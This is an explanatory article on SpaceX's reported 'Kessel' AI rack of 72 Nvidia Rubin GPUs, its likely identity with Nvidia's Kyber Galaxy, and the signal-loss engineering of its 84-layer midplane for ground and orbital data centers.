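# SpaceX's Kessel rack: 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs for orbital data centers

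## The reports and the hardware they describe

Kessel is the reported codename of an AI computer that SpaceX is developing. Each unit would link 72 Nvidia Rubin graphics processors with connections fast enough for software to treat them as one very large processor. The design is based on Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a machine for data centers on the ground. According to the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, SpaceX intends to replace the copper cables that connect the processors with a single 84-layer circuit board. It would use Kessel both on the ground and aboard its Starmind satellites, a fleet of orbiting computers that it has not yet launched.

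The codename and the details of the circuit board come from analysts' reports in November 2026. SpaceX and Nvidia had already said in August that they were adapting the NVL72 for orbit. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a very similar system that it designed with SpaceX.

### The Vera Rubin NVL72

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, carries out thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers developed GPUs to draw images, but the chips also suit neural networks, which mostly multiply large grids of numbers. A central processing unit, or CPU, is the general-purpose chip that every computer has. In an AI system, the CPUs prepare data, run ordinary programs and hand work to the GPUs. Nvidia argues that this CPU work is growing because AI agents run code and use software tools between model calls, and that a slow CPU leaves the GPUs idle. StorageReview's *SpaceXAI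 Adopts NVIDIA Vera CPUs for Grok* (2026) reports that Nvidia makes this argument for Vera, the CPU in the Kessel rack.

Each Rubin GPU combines two pieces of silicon in one package, with 336 billion transistors in total and 288 gigabytes of fast memory alongside, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The largest models need more memory than that. At four bits per weight, the two trillion weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of one such model would fill one terabyte, more than three Rubin GPUs can hold. The system also needs memory for the text it is working on. Operators therefore spread a single model over many GPUs.

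Splitting a model across GPUs creates traffic between them. In one common method, each GPU multiplies its own slice of a layer, and then all of them must combine their partial results before any can begin the next layer. A large model has dozens of layers, sometimes more than a hundred, and runs through all of them for every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. Many recent models add another kind of traffic because they contain many sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which process any given token. If the right expert is on another GPU, the data has to travel there and back. The GPUs often have nothing else to compute during these exchanges, so if the connection is slow, adding more GPUs soon stops helping.

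NVLink is Nvidia's high-speed connection reserved for traffic between GPUs. The sixth generation, which the NVL72 uses, has a total bandwidth of 260 terabytes per second across the rack, according to Wccftech's *Here’s a Look at One of the World’s Most Complex AI Systems*. That is about 3.6 terabytes per second for each of the 72 GPUs, or about a sixth of the 22 terabytes per second at which a Rubin GPU can access its own memory. NVLink is still much faster than ordinary data-center networking, so it matters a great deal to designers which GPUs it connects. The 72 GPUs in the rack can share the work of one layer, but software has to divide the job more coarsely when it extends beyond them.

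The hardware is built as a rack, the tall steel cabinet used in data centers. Manufacturers measure equipment height in rack units (U) of 44.45 mm, and a common 42U rack has just under 1.9 meters of usable height. In the NVL72, the equipment slides in as flat drawers called trays. Compute trays hold the GPUs and CPUs, while switch trays hold the NVLink switch chips. Every GPU links to those switches, so data can travel from any GPU to any other without passing through a third. In the ground version, cartridges of copper cable inside the rack connect the compute trays to the switch trays.

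| Part | Number | Each one has | Total for the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | 72 | 288 GB of memory; 50 petaflops for running models | 20.7 TB; 3.6 exaflops |
| Vera CPU | 36 | 88 cores; 1.5 TB of memory | 3,168 cores; 54 TB |
| Compute tray | 18 | 4 GPUs and 2 CPUs | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |
| Switch tray | 9 | NVLink switch chips | 260 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth |

A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops. The figures here assume calculations on numbers of only four bits. The memory, core and exaflop totals are the figures for one chip multiplied by the number of chips. According to Particle.news' *Nvidia Details Vera Rubin AI Rack With 10x Performance-Per-Watt*, the whole rack weighs nearly two tons and contains about 1,300 microchips. On the ground, the floor only has to support that weight, but putting the rack in orbit means lifting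 all of it by rocket.

### Starmind before Kessel

SpaceX made its orbital computing plan public in January 2026, when it asked the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator that licenses satellite communications, to approve a constellation of up to one million satellites that would operate as data centers. *SpaceX AI Constellation* (ORAC, 2026), an aviation forum post from the end of that month, quotes the filing. The satellites would fly at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 km, in shells up to 50 km thick. In the filing, SpaceX described the project as "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses the full power output of its star. The filing reflects the company's ambitions more than its production plans.

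On its project page, *Starmind*, SpaceX gives the more practical reason that electrical power on Earth is getting harder to find. The satellites would follow a sun-synchronous orbit, whose plane keeps a nearly fixed angle to the Sun. With the right angle, they would have sunlight almost all the time. They would compute on board and send the results by laser to Starlink, SpaceX's existing network of internet satellites. The plan suits work that needs a lot of calculation but produces little output, such as generating a chatbot's answer, which is a few kilobytes of text.

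The individual satellite was largely unknown until June, when Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, and Ian Dahl, its director of satellite engineering, presented the first design, AI1, in a promotional video. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) put the full constellation at 120 gigawatts, enough for tens of millions of GPUs and possibly 100 million. Divided among a million satellites, that is 120 kilowatts each, the same average power that SpaceX gave in June for AI1's computing payload. If each satellite carried 72 GPUs, the total would be 72 million, which is within the Ars Technica range. The figures for the June satellite and the January constellation are therefore consistent. SpaceX had not yet named a chip, however, and *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* (James, 2026) described the chip payload as interchangeable.

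On 4 August, SpaceX announced that it was designing AI1's payload with Nvidia and that each satellite would carry Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs. Musk added separately that all of SpaceX's future GPUs would come from Nvidia. Arkolith's *SpaceX Puts Nvidia's Rubin Chips Into Orbit* noted that the announcement omitted the launch date, number of satellites, power budget, cooling design, costs and customers.

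Later that month, during Hot Chips, a yearly conference on processor design, Nvidia said the first Starmind satellite would use an "optimized" Vera Rubin NVL72. Engineers from Nvidia and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, would adapt the rack to the limits on power, heat, reliability and size in space, while keeping the same architecture and software as on the ground. StorageReview pointed out that Nvidia gave no launch date or capacity. Nvidia also listed the whole orbital payload among its forward-looking statements, the legal category for plans that may not come true.

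Musk gave a launch date almost immediately. OODA Loop's *SpaceX orbital data center launch moved up to 2027, Musk says* quotes his post saying that SpaceX and Nvidia had designed a "space-optimized Vera Rubin NVL72 system" for launch in the fourth quarter of 2027, with "significant scale" in 2028. Musk described a finished design, while Nvidia spoke around the same time of adapting one. Both accounts can be true if the architecture was settled but the engineering was not, which is probably the safer reading. The most important fact about the hardware, that SpaceX wants to put a modified NVL72 in orbit, was on record more than two months before anyone outside reported the name Kessel.

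### Where the account of Kessel comes from

SemiAnalysis published its description in a post on X on the morning of 11 November 2026, Beijing time. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported its contents the same day in *曝SpaceX探索服务器机架层“去英伟达化”* (2026). By that account, Kessel keeps the 72 GPUs, 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays of the ground rack. The trays sit back to back on either side of a passive midplane, a rigid circuit board in the middle of the chassis that carries signals and has no processors. SpaceX would buy the chips from Nvidia and choose most of the surrounding parts itself. SemiAnalysis called the design a "mini Kyber", after a later Nvidia ground rack that also uses a circuit board instead of cables. It left open whether the smaller board would make the idea practical.

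The story reached most English-language readers through Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX develops its own ‘Kessel’ rack-scale system featuring 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs*, also of 11 November, which credits SemiAnalysis. ServerNews' *SpaceX разрабатывает стоечную систему Kessel на базе NVIDIA VR200 NVL72* (2026) is a Russian retelling of the Tom's Hardware article. In China, 金融界's *只买芯片不买整机！SpaceX能如愿“去英伟达化”吗？* (2026) and 财联社's *绕过英伟达采购其他周边组件！SpaceX据悉正在自研AI机架* (2026) both attribute the design to SemiAnalysis. The five articles, though in three languages, therefore count as only one source for the layout of the rack.

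Retelling has also made some details unclear, including the number of GPUs in a Kyber rack. IT之家 compares Kessel with a Kyber rack of 144 GPUs, twice Kessel's 72, whereas 财联社 and ServerNews give Kyber 576, eight times Kessel's number. Since 576 is four times 144, 144 is probably the number of packages and 576 the number of pieces of silicon inside them. Kessel's 72 is a count of packages, so 144 is the fair comparison.

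A forecast by Jeff Pu, an analyst at the brokerage GF Securities, is the one partial outside check on SemiAnalysis. Posted on 10 November, it counts in Kessel racks, each with 72 Rubin GPUs and a liquid cooling loop that gives off heat through exterior radiators. EconoTimes' *Jeff Pu's 5 GW SpaceX Orbital AI Forecast Exceeds Rack Calculations* (2026) describes the post and finds that its power figures do not add up to its headline number. From the dates, either Pu or SemiAnalysis could have had the name first, because the morning of 11 November in Beijing was still the evening of 10 November in New York. They may also have shared informants, since analysts who follow the same component suppliers can easily pick up the same talk. Pu's post therefore lends some support to the codename and the number of GPUs but, as EconoTimes describes it, has no bearing on the circuit board.

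FUNDA, a research newsletter, claimed that SpaceX had ordered 6,000 racks for 2027. EconoTimes calls the order unverified. If SpaceX or a supplier confirmed it, the order would be the strongest evidence in the story, because ordering 6,000 racks costs far more than sketching one.

It is hard to judge from SemiAnalysis's record how far to trust the firm on a board like this. In July 2026 it reported that Kyber had slipped to 2028 because of problems with its midplane. An Nvidia representative replied, "Our roadmap is intact", without giving further details. Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026), noted that this could refer to the original schedule or to one that Nvidia had already revised, so the reply does not settle whether the report was right. Still, SemiAnalysis had been following this exact type of part for months before it wrote about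 Kessel, which counts in its favor on the technical details.

In statements up to August, SpaceX confirmed the partnership with Nvidia, the Rubin and Vera chips, the NVL72 as the basis of the orbital computer, and a target of late 2027 for the first launch. The claims about the midplane, its 84 layers, its material grade, the back-to-back trays and the separate purchase of parts all come from SemiAnalysis. SpaceX also hasn't announced a target of 5 gigawatts in orbit, the figure in Pu's forecast. According to EconoTimes, SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that nobody had proven orbital AI computing at commercial scale and that the timeline might be impossible to determine.

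The claim that Kessel would also be used on the ground likewise rests on SemiAnalysis, and it may matter more in the near term than the orbital one. SpaceX's data centers, all on Earth, had 1.7 gigawatts of installed capacity on 30 September 2026, up from 0.6 a year earlier. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, a SemiAnalysis article from the week before the Kessel post, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) put the company's goal for 2027 at about 13 gigawatts, with 3.6 under construction, and judged it possible. Morgan Stanley expects a little over 8 by the end of that year, according to 金融界, and blames the shortfall on chips, power and financing. Even the lower forecast implies thousands of new racks on the ground before the first Starmind satellite has been in orbit for long. If its own design lets SpaceX buy cheaper parts or assemble racks faster, the company would have a reason to build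 Kessel even if few satellites ever fly.

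## Who designs the system: Kessel, Kyber Galaxy and the Space-1 module

Three Rubin-based computers for space became public in 2026. Nvidia announced two of them, the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module in March and Kyber Galaxy in December. Kessel is the third, and neither Nvidia nor SpaceX has announced anything under that name.

| | Space-1 Vera Rubin Module | Kessel | Kyber Galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Nvidia | SpaceX, using Nvidia's chips | Nvidia, jointly with SpaceX |
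| GPUs and CPUs | Rubin and Vera silicon on one small module | 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs | 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs |
| Interconnect | Direct link between GPU and CPU | NVLink through an 84-layer midplane | NVLink without cables |
| Intended spacecraft | Satellites of various companies | Starmind (and data centers on the ground) | Starmind, later perhaps other companies' satellites |
| Became public | March 2026, from Nvidia | November 2026, from SemiAnalysis | 1 December 2026, from Nvidia |
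| Status | Announced for sale at a later date | Reported by analysts only | Announced; launch planned for 2027, no firm delivery date |

Kessel and Kyber Galaxy contain the same number of the same chips and would fly on the same satellites, so they may well be the same machine. The Space-1 module is a much smaller product for other buyers.

### The Space-1 module

Nvidia presented the module at its GTC developer conference as a computer for spacecraft with tight limits on size, weight and power. Nvidia claims it provides up to 25 times the AI computing of an H100 for running models in space. The H100 is a data-center GPU from 2022, two generations older than Rubin. It is a natural baseline because the startup Starcloud put one into orbit in November 2025.

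The ratio matches Nvidia's ratings for the two chips. A Rubin GPU delivers 50 petaflops with four-bit numbers, and an H100 delivers about 2 with eight-bit numbers. Part of the gain comes from using shorter numbers, so a model that needs eight bits to stay accurate would gain less. The match also suggests that Nvidia was comparing single GPUs. By the same measure, 72 Rubin GPUs would equal 1,800 H100s if the chips ran as fast in orbit as on the ground.

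In March, Nvidia listed companies that it said were using its space computers. The list included Planet Labs, which photographs the Earth from orbit, and Starcloud, which wants to build orbital data centers, but not SpaceX. It also covered smaller Nvidia computers that were already on sale, so the companies on it had not necessarily ordered the module.

A module of this size suits a satellite that has to sort its own images or steer itself. It can't hold the largest language models, which need the many closely linked GPUs of a system like Kyber Galaxy.

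### Kyber Galaxy

Nvidia (2026) announced Kyber Galaxy in Washington as the main hardware of its NVIDIA Space Computing platform. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), NVLink joins its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs into a single system, as it does on the ground. A cableless design fits the hardware into about a third of the space, and Nvidia has added radiation protection.

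Kyber Galaxy is easy to confuse with Kyber, Nvidia's later ground rack for Rubin Ultra GPUs. Kyber Galaxy has 72 ordinary Rubin GPUs, the same number as the Vera Rubin NVL72, and seems to share with Kyber only the idea of avoiding cables.

Both companies describe the design as joint work. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's business with large data centers, called it "designed in partnership with SpaceX", and Musk spoke of "codesigning Kyber Galaxy with NVIDIA". They have been much less clear about who did what. Nvidia says the partnership combines its knowledge of computing with SpaceX's knowledge of space engineering. That could mean Nvidia designed the electronics and SpaceX the structure and cooling, but they could also have divided the work differently.

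Nvidia expects the system to run inference (using a trained model to get answers) for users on Earth, where power and cooling limit new data centers. It also expects the system to analyze images and sensor readings in orbit, because satellites collect more data than they can process themselves. TechSpot finds the second use more concrete, since sending every image to the ground takes bandwidth and time. But that use is further from SpaceX's description of Starmind as a fleet that mainly answers requests from the ground. An imaging company would have to send its data to a Kyber Galaxy satellite by radio or laser, or build a satellite large enough to carry both the cameras and the rack.

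The software is largely the same as on Earth. Nvidia is extending CUDA, its programming platform for GPUs, to orbit, along with its library for running language models quickly. It is also adding new tools for geographic data and radio signals. A developer whose model already runs on a Vera Rubin NVL72 should have little to rewrite, which is a considerable advantage over a chip made specially for space.

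SpaceX is the only customer Nvidia has named so far. The two companies plan to turn the design into a reference architecture that other firms could use to build their own orbital computers. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) describes the platform as intended for Starmind and potentially other AI spacecraft. Nvidia already shares designs for ground-based systems this way. According to ServerNews, it has published open specifications for its Vera Rubin racks.

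SpaceX would thus be helping to create a computer that its competitors could also fly. This could make sense if SpaceX expects its advantage to come from cheap launches. Musk emphasizes launch in the release, crediting full reuse of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, with making it possible to deliver Starmind satellites in large numbers. More buyers would also spread the cost of developing the parts. However, neither company has given its reasons, and Nvidia offers the product's features only on a "when-and-if-available" basis.

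### Is Kyber Galaxy the same machine as Kessel?

Nobody seems to have said publicly that Kessel and Kyber Galaxy are the same system. Nvidia didn't mention Kessel when it presented Kyber Galaxy, and the November reports about Kessel came out before anyone outside the companies was using the name Kyber Galaxy. The case that they are the same has to rest on how well their descriptions match.

Kessel and Kyber Galaxy match closely. Both start from the Vera Rubin NVL72, keep all of its GPUs and CPUs, and remove the NVLink cables. SpaceX is involved in both, and both are meant for Starmind. SemiAnalysis called Kessel a "mini Kyber" three weeks before Nvidia unveiled a 72-GPU system with Kyber in its name. Both names also appear in *Star Wars*, where Kessel is a mining planet and kyber crystals are used in lightsabers. The shared theme is weak evidence, because Nvidia was already using Kyber for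 a ground rack and anyone naming a smaller relative could have picked it up.

The timing supports the same conclusion. In August, SpaceX and Nvidia said they were adapting the NVL72 for the first Starmind satellites. Removing thousands of cable connections from a system like this takes a lot of engineering, and SpaceX seems unlikely to pay for that work twice, once with Nvidia and once alone, for the same spacecraft.

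However, the reports on Kessel put it in ground data centers as well as in orbit, whereas Nvidia has described Kyber Galaxy only as a system for space. SemiAnalysis presented Kessel as a way for SpaceX to rely less on Nvidia's finished hardware, while Kyber Galaxy is an Nvidia-branded product. "Cableless" is also a broader term than "midplane", because trays can connect without cables either by plugging into a central circuit board or by plugging directly into one another.

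If the two are identical, SemiAnalysis saw SpaceX's side of a joint project and gave SpaceX too much credit. Calling Kessel SpaceX's "own" rack would then be misleading, since Nvidia helped design it and intends to offer the design to others. The reported purchasing arrangement could still be correct, because a company building from a reference architecture may buy the chips and source the other parts itself.

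If Kessel and Kyber Galaxy are entirely separate, the word "own" is accurate, but the claim that Kessel is meant for orbit becomes doubtful, because Musk has tied Kyber Galaxy to Starmind and SpaceX plans to fly it there. Kessel would then be a ground rack, a design for some later satellite, or a plan that SpaceX had already dropped when the reports appeared.

The evidence best fits a third possibility, that there is one basic design in two versions. A rack in a building in Tennessee does not need low-outgassing materials, which give off very little vapor in a vacuum, and SpaceX would be unlikely to pay to protect it against the radiation found in orbit. If the ground use that SemiAnalysis reported is real, the ground and space machines must therefore differ in some parts, though they could still have the same midplane and nearly the same trays. On this reading, Kessel is the internal name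 for the shared design, or for SpaceX's versions of it, and Kyber Galaxy is the space version that Nvidia sells. SpaceX could then claim the ground version as its own, but the orbital version only as joint work.

This is still an inference, but a layer count from Nvidia or a look at the board inside a Kyber Galaxy would do much to settle it. For now, Nvidia's figures are probably a fair guide to what Kessel would be like in orbit, but a poor guide to its size or weight on the ground.

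### Buying chips instead of finished trays

Of the details in the Kessel report, the purchasing arrangement would most change the relationship between Nvidia and SpaceX. It concerns when in a rack's production Nvidia hands over to SpaceX.

A Vera Rubin rack starts as chip packages, each containing silicon and the connections that join it to a board. The packages go onto a compute board with parts that regulate voltage and carry signals. The board goes into a tray with cooling plates and network hardware, and the trays go into a rack with power supplies, coolant pipes and NVLink cables. In this generation, Nvidia supplies finished compute modules as well as complete racks, so customers have little control over what is on the board.

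SpaceX would step in much earlier. According to IT之家, it plans to buy the chip packages directly and skip Nvidia's "L6" compute boards. Server makers number the stages of assembly, and L6 is roughly the stage when a board already has its chips and other parts mounted. SpaceX would order its own boards, choose their manufacturers and the other components, and hire someone to assemble the trays. It would then have to test the result as a working rack.

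Nvidia would still have a large role. According to 财联社, SpaceX would keep buying Nvidia products including AI accelerators, CPUs, switches and networking components. It isn't clear whether "switches" means bare NVLink switch chips or assembled hardware; the latter would leave SpaceX much less to design. In either case, every chip that does the computing or carries data between GPUs would come from Nvidia.

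There is a practical reason for this. SemiAnalysis argues in its analysis of the Vera Rubin platform that only Nvidia has a leading or near-leading product for every major chip in an AI server, from the GPU and CPU to the network card. Nvidia also owns NVLink, so SpaceX could not simply put another company's switch chip in the middle of the rack. IT之家's headline described the project as "de-Nvidia-ization" at the rack level, but at the chip level SpaceX has moved toward Nvidia.

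SpaceX committed to Nvidia in August, when Musk said that it would use only Nvidia GPUs "because they are the best" (Shilov, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceX will exclusively use Nvidia GPUs*). SemiAnalysis says that SpaceX had seriously considered Google's TPUs and AMD's chips, and thinks that it probably chose Nvidia for financial reasons. Having made this promise in public, SpaceX can no longer threaten to switch chip suppliers to get a better price. It can still bargain over everything around the chips, and Kessel would open that part of the bill to negotiation. This may be a coincidence, but it makes the reported plan a sensible next step after the August commitment rather than a reversal of it.

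By designing its own boards, SpaceX could make suppliers compete and perhaps pay less for materials. It could also tailor the hardware to its needs, which ServerNews considers especially important for orbit. A standard compute board has to suit all data center customers, few of whom care about its weight.

In return, SpaceX would take over responsibility for design, testing, production quality and parts supply, which Nvidia now handles for its customers. Customers can send back a finished Nvidia tray that fails, but with a Kessel tray, SpaceX first has to find out whether the fault is in Nvidia's chip, in the board, or in how a contractor joined them, and the companies involved may not agree. The midplane adds to the risk, since SemiAnalysis blames the same kind of part for the reported delay to Nvidia's Kyber rack.

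Delay could cost more than cheaper parts would save. SemiAnalysis expects SpaceX to rent out computing capacity for 30 to 50 million dollars per megawatt per year, enough to recover the cost of construction in less than a year. At those prices, opening a gigawatt of rented capacity one month late would lose SpaceX 2.5 to 4.2 billion dollars in revenue. If Nvidia's trays are scarce and SpaceX can get boards sooner by ordering them itself, it would gain the same amount for each month saved. On the ground at least, the case for Kessel depends more on speed than on the price of its parts.

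Nvidia would sell the same number of chips per rack as before, but it would lose the revenue from the boards and, as 财联社 points out, some of its influence over suppliers. A company that orders components for many AI racks can demand good prices and early deliveries, and each large customer that stops buying boards from Nvidia slightly weakens that position. Other customers could follow SpaceX if Kessel succeeds.

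ServerNews also sees a possible benefit for Nvidia. The largest cloud companies increasingly design their own AI chips, and Nvidia would prefer that they build their own racks around Nvidia chips instead. A customer with more freedom over the hardware has one less reason to leave. Some customers had already redesigned the rack before Kessel. ServerNews has reported that Amazon's cloud division made the previous generation's 72-GPU rack less compact to depend less on Nvidia, and that Meta spread a similar system over six racks so that air could cool it. SpaceX would be going further than either if it really buys bare packages.

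Nvidia also owns part of SpaceX. It held nearly 123 million shares, worth about 21 billion dollars at the end of June 2026 and closer to 17 billion by mid-August, according to TLDR (2026), a technology newsletter. The stake began as an investment in Musk's AI company, xAI, which he later merged into SpaceX. As a shareholder, Nvidia benefits a little from whatever SpaceX saves, though surely much less than it would from selling the boards. The stake matters more as a sign of how close the companies are. Given the stake and the joint work on Kyber Galaxy, SpaceX is unlikely to be designing Kessel against Nvidia's wishes.

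A smaller deal shows that Nvidia will sell SpaceX less than a full rack. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceXAI will deploy standalone Nvidia Vera CPUs for Grok's agentic workloads* describes an August agreement under which SpaceX's AI business takes Vera CPUs without the GPUs that normally accompany them. Meta made a similar agreement earlier in the year. This is only a partial precedent, because a customer that buys CPUs separately can still receive them on Nvidia-designed boards.

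### Kessel in data centers on the ground

SpaceX has said publicly that it will use the Vera Rubin platform on Earth. StorageReview reports that the company plans to use it to expand the infrastructure behind its chatbot, Grok, as it grows toward gigawatts of capacity. The announcement doesn't specify whether the chips will arrive in Nvidia's standard racks or in SpaceX's version, and only the SemiAnalysis report suggests SpaceX's version. Retellings of that report differ in how firmly they state this. Tom's Hardware presented ground and orbital use side by side, while ServerNews mentioned use in both places only as one account of the plan.

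The ground program is large enough to justify a custom rack. Knuhtsen and colleagues compare the roughly 13 gigawatts SpaceX wants by the end of 2027 with all the data-center capacity Google has built since 1999. Much of the new construction is around Colossus, SpaceX's existing AI site in Tennessee, and the company also plans data centers on part of its Starbase rocket grounds in Texas. No report connects Kessel to a particular site. A shortage of power may delay these projects before a shortage of racks does, because SemiAnalysis has found that they need more electricity than is now available.

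On the ground, Kessel would have to compete with Nvidia's standard rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which began shipping earlier in 2026, has the same number of GPUs and needs no new circuit board. SpaceX's version would have to be cheaper, arrive sooner or be easier to assemble, since it would have fewer high-speed cables to install and check. It would also need to be ready soon. A rack available only in late 2027 would miss most of that year's construction, so standard racks will probably fill the first new buildings whatever happens to Kessel.

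SpaceX can't easily repair a rack in orbit, but it could run hundreds of closely related ones in its data centers on the ground and learn which boards and connectors fail. Orders for the ground version would also give board makers a reason to set up production before anyone knows how many satellites will fly. Both benefits depend on how much the two versions have in common, and they would shrink if the companies had to change the midplane itself for space.

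## The 84-layer circuit board that replaces the NVLink cables

The midplane is the most radical part of the Kessel design, but Nvidia had already begun replacing cables with circuit boards. The compute trays of the previous generation contained delicate cables that workers could easily damage during assembly. Nvidia replaced them with small circuit boards that plug into one another, which it says cut the assembly of a tray from two hours to five minutes (Chu, Patel and Nishball, *Vera Rubin*, 2026). It kept the NVLink cables between the trays, which are much harder to replace because they carry faster signals over longer distances.

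### The cables in the standard rack

Nvidia packs the NVLink cables of the Vera Rubin NVL72 into four cartridges at the back of the rack. The cartridges hold about 5,000 copper cables with a combined length of over two miles, an average of a little more than 60 centimeters each. They arrive assembled and tested, so whoever builds the rack installs four cartridges instead of thousands of separate cables.

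Each cable is a differential pair, two conductors that carry opposite versions of the same signal. The receiver measures the difference between them. Outside interference usually affects both conductors alike, so it mostly cancels out.

The number of pairs follows from the bandwidth. A Rubin GPU can send 1.8 terabytes per second over NVLink while receiving the same amount, or 14.4 terabits per second each way. One lane carries 0.2 terabits per second in one direction, so the GPU needs 72 lanes out and 72 lanes in. With a separate pair for each lane, that would take 144 pairs per GPU and 10,368 for the rack. But NVLink 6 sends both directions over the same pair at the same time, which halves the count to 72 pairs per GPU:

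72 GPUs × 72 pairs = 5,184 pairs

Counting from the switch end gives the same total, because the rack has 36 switch chips with 144 pairs each. That total also fits Nvidia's rounded figure of 5,000. Chu and colleagues note that the previous generation needed just as many cables for half the bandwidth. Without two-way signaling, Nvidia would have needed to fit about 10,000 cables into a space where 5,000 were already causing reliability problems.

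Two-way signaling makes signals harder to receive. The voltage on the pair is the sum of both signals, so each chip has to subtract its own transmission to recover what the other chip sent. Its own signal is at full strength, while the incoming one has weakened along the way. If only a hundredth of the incoming power arrives, the chip's own signal is a hundred times stronger. Chu and colleagues warn that slight timing errors in the subtraction can break the link, and that NVLink 6 tolerates much less signal loss as a result. This makes Kessel's design harder, because circuit boards lose more signal than cables do.

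### A signal's path through Kessel

Large computers connected their cards through circuit boards long before they used cables. Cards plugged into a backplane, a board at the rear of the chassis, and later into midplanes, which shortened the copper paths by accepting cards from both sides. Connector Supplier's *Cable Backplanes Come of Age* describes how signals then became so fast that even short traces, the copper lines on a board, weakened and distorted them too much. Cables took over many of the longest connections. SpaceX would be returning to the older arrangement with faster signals than it was originally designed to carry.

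In Kessel, a signal from a GPU would cross the compute tray's board to a connector at the back. A pin would carry it into a metal-lined hole in the midplane, and the hole would connect to a trace on one of the inner layers. The trace would run across the midplane to a position opposite the right switch tray, where a second hole would bring the signal out to a connector on the other face. The signal would then cross the switch tray's board to the switch chip. The switch would send the data to the receiving GPU along a similar route, so every message between two GPUs would pass through the midplane twice.

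This path assumes that the compute trays plug into one face and the switch trays into the other, the simplest reading of the back-to-back layout SemiAnalysis reported. The firm also described the midplane as passive, so it would have no repeaters to amplify weakened signals. When ServeTheHome covered the similar midplane in Kyber, one reader suspected that a board with so many long copper paths would need them.

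The board needs its layers mainly because two traces on the same layer would short-circuit if they crossed, whereas cables can pass over one another. Each of the 18 compute trays has to connect to each of the 9 switch trays, which makes 162 connections of 32 pairs each. Even connecting each of three trays to each of three others is impossible on a single layer without a crossing, so a board designer has to move one of the crossing traces to another layer.

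Signal layers also need grounded copper sheets between them to keep signals on neighboring layers from interfering. If these sheets alternate with signal layers, an 84-layer board has room for about 41 signal layers, with roughly 126 pairs on each. That many pairs would fit easily side by side on a board half a meter wide. The traces are crowded only around the connectors, where they have to pass between rows of holes. Often only one pair fits through each gap, but every extra signal layer provides another set of gaps.

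Some layers may also have to carry power. heise online's *Kyber Rack* says that power and data both pass through the midplane in Nvidia's later rack, but it isn't clear whether Kessel would do the same. If it did, fewer than 41 layers would be left for NVLink.

Kessel's midplane has 84 layers, far more than the 15 to 20 that ServerNews gives for an ordinary high-end server motherboard or the 32 that Chu and colleagues give for the NVLink switch board in the Vera Rubin rack. That count may not be unprecedented, since I-Connect007 reports up to 104 layers for some boards inside Rubin servers. But those boards only have to fit inside a tray, while Kessel's midplane has to reach all 27 trays.

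### How much signal a board loses

Engineers measure signal loss in decibels (dB). A loss of 3 dB leaves about half the power, 10 dB leaves a tenth and 20 dB leaves a hundredth. Losses in decibels add up along the path, so doubling the length of a trace doubles its loss.

Part of the loss happens in the insulation. A fast signal travels as an electromagnetic wave that extends into the material around the copper, and the material turns some of its energy into heat. The amount depends on the frequency, f, and on two properties of the material. The dielectric constant, Dk, describes how strongly the material responds to an electric field. The dissipation factor, Df, also called the loss tangent, describes how much of the field's energy it absorbs. For a trace buried inside a board, with f in gigahertz:

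dielectric loss in dB per meter ≈ 91 × f × √Dk × Df

An NVLink lane runs at 224 gigabits per second, including error correction. At two bits per symbol, which is usual at this speed, that is 112 billion symbols per second. The fastest alternation between symbols completes one cycle every two symbols, at 56 GHz. *GTC 2026 Outlook* (SEMIVISION, 2026) gives M9 laminate a dielectric constant of about 3.0 and a dissipation factor of 0.0007. With these values, the formula gives a dielectric loss of 6.2 dB per meter, or 3.1 dB for a half-meter trace, a plausible length for one of the longer runs in Kessel. The actual loss is probably somewhat higher, because the dissipation factor tends to rise with frequency and manufacturers usually measure it at lower frequencies.

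The copper causes more signal loss than the insulation does. At 56 GHz, nearly all the current flows within about 0.3 micrometers of the surface, so most of the metal in the trace carries almost none of it. Any roughness deeper than that forces the current to follow the bumps, which is why Nvidia moved to smoother copper foil for Rubin. Even with perfectly smooth copper, a trace 0.1 mm wide between ground planes a quarter of a millimeter apart would lose roughly 15 dB over half a meter. The insulation would bring the total to about 18 dB, leaving less than 2 percent of the original power. The boards in the trays at either end, the connectors and the holes would add further losses. Cables lose less largely because their conductors are much thicker.

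Even for the slower connections inside the trays, which run at 64 gigabits per second with a top frequency of about 16 GHz, Chu and colleagues consider it challenging to send signals over about half a meter of circuit board. At 56 GHz, over the same distance in the same material, signal loss is 3.5 times as high in the insulation and nearly twice as high in the copper. If Kessel is feasible, most of its traces are probably well under half a meter long. Making the board smaller reduces the loss more than any likely improvement in the material.

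### What M10 would change

The grades follow Panasonic's Megtron series, which the industry treats as a standard, so an M7 laminate from any manufacturer has about the same dielectric constant and dissipation factor as Megtron 7. M10 should therefore absorb less than M9, but how much less is unclear. If its dissipation factor were a third lower, the half-meter trace would lose about 2.1 dB in the insulation instead of 3.1. Saving 1 dB out of 18 helps when a link is close to failing, but it isn't enough if the trace is far too long.

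M10's lower dielectric constant could also reduce loss indirectly, by letting designers make a trace wider without changing its impedance (the ratio of voltage to current that the chips at each end are designed for). A wider trace loses less in the copper, where most of the loss occurs.

According to IT之家, SemiAnalysis thinks that using fewer layers makes the board easier to manufacture but requires a higher-grade laminate. The firm's reasoning is probably that fewer layers leave less room to route the traces, so some have to take longer detours or run closer to their neighbors, and a better laminate makes up for some of the lost signal.

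Availability may be a bigger problem than price. longform.social, which is not an authoritative source, dates M10 testing to early 2026 and expects mass production only in the second half of 2027. SpaceX could build the first few satellites with early batches, but on this schedule, mass production would barely have started when it needed M10 for thousands of ground racks in 2027.

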